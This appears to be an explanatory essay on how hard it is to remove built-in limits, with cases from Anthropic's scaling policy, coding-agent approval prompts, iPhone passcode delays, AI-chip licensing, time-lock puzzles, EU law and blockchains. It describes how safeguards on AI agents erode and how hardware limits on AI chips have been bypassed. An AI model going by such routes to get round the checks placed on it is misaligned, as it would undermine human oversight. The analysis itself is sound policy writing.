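| Anthropic can't yet protect a more capable model | Pause training until the required security is in place | No general promise to pause |
| A competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic keeps only the safeguards it has promised regardless of others |
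| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | No special rule | Delay as needed, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

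The new promises to delay follow the same reasoning. Anthropic will delay if nobody is close behind, or if everyone close behind is being equally careful. These are the cases in which competitors could benefit least from the delay. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules. And some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its strictest security standard, designed to stop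 the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, described a different problem with the old one. It would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable. He felt the pressure himself, but he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

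Any circuit breaker has this weakness if its owner also takes the measurement. If the head of the benefits agency could decide each evening whether the day's cancellations counted as unusual, the head could keep the agents running by reading the numbers generously, without lifting the breaker.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The sharpest criticism came from Mowshowitz, who argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to. He also pointed out that the old footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when a competitor was passing a threshold or about to, while the new policy lets Anthropic cross one first.

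Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. In a post on the day of the change, Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that it was easy to get the opposite impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Habryka agreed with Karnofsky that the old policy had been unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but he thought people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise.

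Williams and Freund, two outside researchers, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they first reacted rather negatively to the change, mainly because of the lost promise, but then came round to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They also valued the new policy's regular reports on risk. But they worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies might weaken their promises without offering anything in return. They also argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

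Anthropic's decision is the best evidence among these cases that competition leads people to lift limits. According to Karnofsky, the company saw no realistic way to meet the next set of requirements in time without pausing or slowing down almost as much. A developer with no competitors would have lost revenue by waiting, but no one could have overtaken it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

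The evidence has gaps, though. The promise had never stopped Anthropic from training a model, so the company was avoiding a constraint it expected rather than one it had already faced. Its explanation is also convenient for the company, since it presents carrying on as the responsible choice. Karnofsky rejects the usual view that this is a coordination problem, in which everyone would stop if they could trust the others to stop. He thinks some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

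Despite competition, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cost money to run and annoy customers when they block innocent requests, but Anthropic said it had been able to introduce the safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost. The limit it dropped, by contrast, might have halted its main business for years.

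### Approval prompts in coding agents

Companies controlled the limits discussed so far, but users of AI agents can lift some limits themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks by default for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command, but users can tell it to stop asking.

Many users approve all of the agent's actions automatically, and more do so as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people used the agent in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

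Part of this increase may come from differences between users rather than changes in their habits. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. Others may have needed time to discover the setting.

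Users who stopped approving each action may still have been supervising the agent. New users interrupted it in 5 percent of its turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This approach is plausible for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It would work less well for an agent that cancels benefits, because a claimant may miss the rent before anyone steps in.

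The prompts may also have been a weak safeguard. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of them, but nobody knows how many of the refusals prevented damage or how many of the approvals were careless. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real". He preferred Claude Code's newer automatic mode, in which software determines which actions to block, although he noted that it would have missed 11 percent of the cases in one test.

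Fatigue explains the change at least as well as competition does. A hobbyist programmer with no rivals would also tire of approving each action. Competition may matter more to the companies that make coding agents, since a product that required every approval might lose customers to one that didn't, but we can't tell from the usage figures. The figures do illustrate how a limit can weaken without any single decision to abandon it. Each user changes a setting for a good practical reason, and a growing share of the work goes ahead without prior approval.

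The decline is also far from complete, since even the most experienced users kept some approvals in more than half of their sessions. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions that customers' own agents took with tools through its service, and that 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible. But people were involved in only 67 percent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. A model made these estimates, sometimes without information about the checks a customer had in place elsewhere.

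### Why so few cases can't settle the matter

These examples are well known because companies disclosed them, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it. If a supplier quietly raised an internal cap, there would be no public filing or criticism to draw attention to it. Limits that companies keep without controversy also get little attention. We therefore can't use the well-known cases to estimate what proportion of all limits have been lifted.

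The stated reasons also call for caution, because each company chose which reasons to publish. NYSE American and Twitter both said their friction had failed. That may well be true, but it is also what a company would prefer to say if it mainly wanted the business back. IEX sells its delay as a product, so it has a strong incentive to praise it.

Only the approval prompts involve limits on AI agents in everyday use, and those figures come from one company and mostly concern software. There is little public evidence about the caps and delays that matter most to the benefits agency. A better test would be to take every operator that capped its agents in a particular month, record each later change to the cap, and compare operators with many competitors to those with none. The companies that host the agents may already have much of the data.

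## Ways to make a designed friction hard to remove

NYSE American planned to switch off its trading delay two weeks after filing the request, and the head of the benefits agency can raise the cap on the agents in a minute. Someone who wants a limit to last longer can build it into a device, tie it to a long calculation, write it into law, or give so many people a say that they rarely agree to change it. People have tried all of these, though mostly on things other than AI agents.

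### Delays built from cable

A programmer can add almost any delay with a single command, which is far cheaper than using special equipment. Ohm and Frankle argue that the rigidity of equipment can still be an advantage. The stock exchange IEX delays orders by sending them through a coil of fibre. It can't shorten the coil by changing software, so traders can rely on the delay staying the same. IEX also needs no program to check that an order has waited, because orders can only arrive through the coil.

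Outsiders can check the delay too. Ohm and Frankle estimate that an experienced observer could trace the cables in the machine room in a few hours, and could also time test orders. An exchange might secretly run a cable around the box, but an inspector would be much more likely to find that than a few hidden lines of code. They suggest that the SEC could keep such boxes in a room it controls, making it hard for an exchange to swap one for another.

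The benefits agency could copy this arrangement by sending every cancellation through a device in the courthouse basement that releases one every 5.8 seconds. To raise the rate, the head of the agency would then have to get someone into the courthouse. But IEX's coil works because every order has to pass through it, whereas the agency's technicians need direct access to the database to repair it. A technician could therefore cancel 100,000 claims by editing the records, without using the device. An auditor could detect this only afterwards, by comparing the number of payments that stopped with the number of cancellations the device released.

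### Ten guesses at a passcode

The iPhone enforces its passcode delays partly through software and partly through a chip. Ohm and Frankle reproduce the delays listed in Apple's January 2018 security guide, and Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* lists longer delays.

| Wrong guess | Wait in the 2018 guide | Wait in the current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | None | 1 minute |
| Fifth | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
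| Sixth | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Seventh | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Eighth | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Ninth | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Total before a tenth guess | 1 hour 36 minutes | 12 hours 21 minutes |

After ten wrong guesses, the phone stops accepting codes, and it erases its contents if the owner has chosen that setting. A thief who tries ten different four-digit codes has one chance in a thousand of getting in.

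Apple chose these waiting times and can change them. A much shorter delay, the roughly 80 milliseconds it takes to test each guess, is harder to remove. The phone has to combine the guess with a secret number that the manufacturer fused into the chip. Software can't extract that number, so a thief can't copy the data and test guesses on a thousand faster computers.

Without Apple's waiting times and limit on guesses, someone could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in 22 hours. Trying every code of six lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. The calculation alone is therefore enough to protect a long code, but a short one depends almost entirely on Apple's limits.

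### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5c used by one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but neither the county nor the FBI could unlock it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), too many wrong guesses might destroy the encryption keys, and the phone ran only software that Apple had signed. On the iPhone 5c, Apple's operating system enforced both the erasure and the waiting times between guesses.

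On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked iPhone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) called for software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after too many wrong passcode guesses, let the FBI enter guesses electronically, and add no delay "beyond what is incurred by Apple hardware". The order told Apple to lift the limits it had written into its software, but not the delay caused by the chip itself.

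Apple refused in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). It argued that the technique could unlock other phones once it existed, and that a government with this power could later demand surveillance software. The order included safeguards against the first risk. The software would run only on Farook's phone, and Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely. Apple replied that nobody could guarantee such control. It did not claim that its engineers were unable to write the software.

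No judge settled the argument, because an outside vendor found a way in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the vendor had worked on its method for many months and was almost 90 percent finished when an FBI unit asked it in February to prioritize the work. The vendor demonstrated the method on 20 March, and on 28 March the government told the court that the FBI had the data. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California then withdrew its order in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

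The county owned the phone and wanted the limits gone, but could not remove them. This is the most encouraging detail for the agency's claimants, because an agency head might likewise be unable to remove a limit from a machine the agency had bought. But Apple could have lifted the limits, and a vendor bypassed them about five weeks after the FBI unit asked.

Apple has since moved more of the protection into hardware. A separate processor called the Secure Enclave now enforces the waiting times, and switching the phone off and on restarts the current wait. Phones first released since autumn 2020 also have a storage chip with built-in code that nobody can change. According to Apple, this chip counts each guess before checking it and erases the protected data once the count passes the maximum. The waiting times still seem to depend on software that Apple signs, so a court might order Apple to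 shorten them. Shorter waits would help the police little if the chip still allowed only ten guesses.

### Limits built into AI chips

Some proposals would build limits into the specialised chips that AI agents run on. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. The bill is meant to catch smugglers and would not restrict how much work a chip does.

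Under offline licensing, a chip counts its own computing and stops when it has used up its allowance, until someone loads a new licence signed with a secret key. A more elaborate design from 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, adds a secure processor that checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules. The processor and the chip sit in a casing that disables them if anyone breaks in. Changing the rules can require signatures from several parties, such as two rival governments.

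A licence of this kind could slow the benefits agency. If an agent needs 30 seconds of one chip's time to cancel a claim, a regulator could limit the agency to about 5,000 cancellations a day by licensing 42 chip-hours a day. But if next year's model needs only three seconds, the same licence allows 50,000. The licence also slows the agency when it restores benefits, because a chip can't easily be made to limit one kind of office work and not another. It does nothing if the agency can rent unlicensed chips elsewhere.

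Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has already had trouble with a simpler limit. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers that ran at about half speed when mining the digital currency Ethereum. Nvidia said the limit relied on a secure check between the chip, its built-in software and the driver, the program that lets a computer use the card. Within three weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in many set-ups. By May 2022 outside programmers had found a way to mine at full speed on later cards with a similar limit.

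Physical access makes such limits even weaker. In October 2025 academic researchers placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove which software they are running. They showed that an attacker could also undermine a similar proof for Nvidia's AI chips. An operator that owns its chips can work on such an attack for months, while a thief has to steal a phone before trying one.

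The manufacturer may not want to enforce limits either. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors in its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. A chip that a foreign government can stop is harder to sell, so Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist.

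### A calculation that more computers can't speed up

Mathematics can impose a delay without a trusted manufacturer. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to lock a message so that nobody, including its sender, could read it before a chosen time. They looked for a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, so that adding computers would not shorten it. Encrypting the message with a key that one computer could find by trial and error in a year would not work, because 365 computers could divide up the possible keys and finish in a day, just as the benefits agency can divide its claims among 834 copies of an agent.

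They chose repeated squaring. As a toy example, start with 2, square it, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 55. Then square that remainder and do the same again. The first results are 4, 16, 36, 31 and 26. The third is 36 because 16 squared is 256, which leaves 36 after division by 55. Suppose the puzzle asks for the result of the thousandth squaring. A second computer can't start at the 501st, because it doesn't yet have the 500th result. (With a number as small as 55 the results soon repeat, which gives the solver an easy way out, but the numbers in a real puzzle are far too large for that.)

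The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because she knows that 55 is 5 × 11. She subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 4 × 10, to get 40. Squaring 2 a thousand times gives 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Euler's theorem lets her replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with its remainder after division by 40, which is 16. She then needs only 2¹⁶, which takes four squarings and leaves a remainder of 31 after division by 55.

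In general, for primes p and q, a starting number a and t squarings:

n = p × q

φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1)

e = 2ᵗ mod φ(n)

a^(2ᵗ) mod n = aᵉ mod n

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The maker adds the final result to the key that unlocks the message, and publishes the sum along with n, a and t. Solvers who compute the result can subtract it from the sum to get the key. To use the shortcut, they would have to find p and q from n, and nobody has published a practical way to do that for large, well-chosen primes. To set a delay of T seconds, the maker estimates that a solver can do S squarings a second and sets t to T × S.

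The maker can unlock the puzzle at any time unless she destroys the primes p and q, and an outsider can't easily verify that she has. If the head of the benefits agency makes the puzzle, it restrains the head only if someone else watches the head erase the primes.

### Thirty-five years in twenty

In April 1999 Ron Rivest made a puzzle of this kind to mark 35 years of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solution would open a time capsule, and he meant the puzzle to take about 35 years to solve. The Register (2019) reports that n had 616 digits and that the puzzle required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. With the shortcut, Rivest needed only a few thousand steps to compute the answer.

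In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalled assuming a speed of 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years, so the 35-year estimate depended heavily on how much faster he expected computers to become.

His forecast was too low. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, dates the first solution to 15 April 2019. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found it after three years and three months of computing on an ordinary processor. A team using a programmable chip finished on 10 May after two months. Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, and the team's chip about 15 million.

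Rivest says in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that the basic challenge "remains unbroken". Both solvers did every squaring without finding the primes, so they did not bypass the limit. Squaring had become much faster, just as following a suspect had become much cheaper. Rivest has since set a replacement, which should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

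The difference in speed between the two solvers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a precise delay. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues thought consumer computers were nearly as fast as those of large intelligence agencies. In 2019 the team's chip was almost 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. A puzzle that took Fabrot 30 days would have taken the team about a day and a half.

A mathematical discovery could remove the delay altogether. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not said which methods are affected, so the announcement is not evidence that anyone can now find Rivest's primes quickly. But it shows that a mathematical limit can fail suddenly, and that the people who find the weakness may keep the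 details secret.

Suppose the agency's auditor locks the password for raising the cap in a puzzle that takes 30 days to solve. As with the notice period, the head could start early and have the password ready before needing it, so the auditor would have to issue a new password and puzzle regularly. A more basic weakness is that the puzzle only hides the password, so the head doesn't need to solve it if a technician can change the program that asks for the password.

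Where exact timing matters, Rivest and colleagues recommend trusted agents instead of a puzzle. These are people or small tamper-proof devices that publish secrets on schedule. The sender splits a key into, say, five shares, any three of which restore it, and locks each share with a different agent's future secret. The message can then still be read if two agents disappear, and bribing two isn't enough to release it early. The timing is more precise than a puzzle's, but the method depends on at least three agents keeping their secrets until the scheduled time and then publishing them.

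### The EU's postponed duties

Legislatures can set a limit that an agency head cannot remove, without special equipment. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk. The benefits agency would have to assign trained people who could override or stop the agents, keep logs for at least six months, and assess the risk to people's rights before using them. However, the Act sets no daily cap, and the person who can stop the agents may report to the agency head.

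These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to delay them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems like the agency's. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, they moved the date by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

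The Commission's main stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Guidance was late too, and some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. But the Commission also presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law and make European business more competitive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Civil-society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's rights.

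The missing standards were a problem because companies might have spent heavily on compliance measures that the standards later made useless. They are a weaker reason for postponing every duty, because an agency can keep logs without waiting for a European standard. The postponement also came before the duties had applied to anyone, so companies had not yet shown what compliance would cost and no claimant had benefited.

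The agency head could not have obtained this postponement alone. It took three institutions, and journalists, companies and campaigners could follow the process. But a head who gave an unlawful order in September 2026 would still have benefited from it. The original Act had also given public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply, so an agency that bought its agents early might have had four more years.

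### Bitcoin's one-megabyte limit

Bitcoin, a digital currency, has no legislature that could postpone anything. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the record of payments. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block of new payments, and the others check it and ignore it if it breaks the rules. Ohm and Frankle explain that the ten-minute interval leaves enough time for each block to reach the whole network, so that the copies agree.

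In 2010 Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, limited blocks to one megabyte. At 250 bytes a payment, that allows 4,000 payments in a block, or fewer than seven a second worldwide. Nakamoto introduced the limit without a vote, and wrote later that year that a short piece of code could raise it when necessary.

By 2015 nobody could raise the limit so easily, because computers with the old software would reject larger blocks. Unless nearly everyone switched, the currency would split in two. Lowering the limit would have been simpler, because the old software would accept smaller blocks. Developers offered rival versions of the software with a limit of eight megabytes in 2015 and two megabytes in 2016, but too few people adopted them.

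In May 2017 more than 50 companies agreed to a plan to double the limit. They included miners (the businesses whose computers add the blocks) with over 80 percent of the network's computing power. Many users and most of the programmers who maintained the main software objected, and the plan's organisers called off the increase in November. Some supporters of larger blocks had already left in August to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

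The old limit survived, but a change that took effect in August 2017 partly bypassed it. The new software moved the digital signatures that authorise payments into a part of the block that old software didn't count, so a block's total size could exceed one megabyte. Even so, the network was badly congested that December, and the average fee per payment briefly passed $50.

### Ethereum's exception

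Ethereum spreads its records over many computers in a similar way, and its supporters advertised that programs on it would run exactly as written. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in one such program, an investment fund called The DAO, and diverted about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, worth around $50 million. The fund's own rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

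Ethereum's users spent those weeks arguing about whether to intervene. On 20 July, less than five weeks after the theft, most of the network switched to software that moved the fund's money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. The switch reversed the effect of the old transactions without erasing them. A minority refused on principle and kept using the original record, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

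Both changes needed thousands of people to cooperate, but those people were much more united in Ethereum's case. The network was only a year old, and its best-known founder, Vitalik Buterin, supported the rescue. The fund had held roughly a seventh of all the currency, so many users stood to get money back, and they had a deadline. Bitcoin's inventor had disappeared years earlier, and Bitcoin's users disagreed about whom larger blocks would help, because larger blocks make payments cheaper but make it more expensive to run a computer that checks those payments.

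Having many participants therefore gives little protection if they all want the same thing. Suppose 50 regional offices each keep a copy of the benefits register and reject any daily list with more than 5,000 cancellations. The head of one office can't raise the cap alone. But if one minister appoints all 50 heads, the minister may be able to get it raised just by sending an email.

### When the limit itself is the mistake

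Making a limit hard to remove also makes mistakes in it hard to correct. China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies' shares, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end trading for the day. The index fell far enough to trigger both halts that afternoon.

On 7 January it happened again, much faster. The index fell 5 percent within about 15 minutes, and its loss reached 7 percent a minute or two after the break. The market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

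The rule probably made the falls worse. After the first halt, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. The Chinese securities regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it explained the suspension. American exchanges set their halts further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. But investors in China were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so it is uncertain how much the rule contributed.

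The authorities could correct their mistake in one evening because they controlled the rule. If they had needed the consent of thousands of investors, or new chips in every exchange, the breaker would still have been in force on 11 January, when the index again fell by about 5 percent. Making the limit easy to tighten but hard to loosen, like Bitcoin's block size limit, would not have helped, because it was too tight to begin with.

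Whether to make a limit permanent depends on which mistake is likely to cost more. Let p be the yearly chance that someone lifts the limit for a bad reason, and H the harm that follows. Let q be the yearly chance that there is a good reason to lift it, and C the cost of being unable to. Making the limit permanent is worthwhile if

pH > qC

Suppose that each year the benefits agency has a 2 percent chance of receiving an unlawful order that would do $300 million of harm, and a 50 percent chance of discovering a fraud that would cost an extra $2.8 million if the cap stayed in place. The expected yearly loss is $6 million without a permanent cap and $1.4 million with one, so the agency should make the cap permanent. If an unlawful order would do only $50 million of harm, the expected loss without a permanent cap would fall to $1 million, and the agency should keep the power to lift the cap.

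A new limit is more likely to be wrong than one that has worked for ten years, so q usually starts high. That is a reason to keep a new limit adjustable while people learn how it works, and to make it harder to remove later. Bitcoin's limit developed this way, though mostly by accident. However, the person in charge during the trial may never agree to give up control.

The table applies the four parts of ease of removal to a cap on the agency's agents. The entries are judgments about typical cases, and a poorly designed version of any method would be easier to remove.

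| | Hardware | Mathematics | Law and outside approval | Dispersed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The manufacturer can often lift it. Someone with physical access may bypass it. | A maker who kept the primes can lift it. A technician can bypass it if the system doesn't depend on the secret. | Legislators or approvers can lift it. An official can break the law. | Enough participants acting together can lift it. A group can leave for another system. |
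| **Cost** | From an accidental software release to months of expert work. | Computing time, unless someone finds a shortcut. | Political effort, or a penalty for breaking the law. | Persuading people with different interests, and perhaps a split. |
| **Speed** | Minutes with a signed update. Weeks or more for a new attack. | The planned delay, or less on faster machines. | Months for a change in the law. Minutes for a breach. | Weeks when interests agree. Years, or never, when they don't. |
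| **Visibility** | High for a device that outsiders can inspect. Low for a secret attack. | Low, because someone can solve the puzzle in private. | High for a change in the law. Lower for a breach, unless someone checks the logs. | High, because participants have to adopt the change. |
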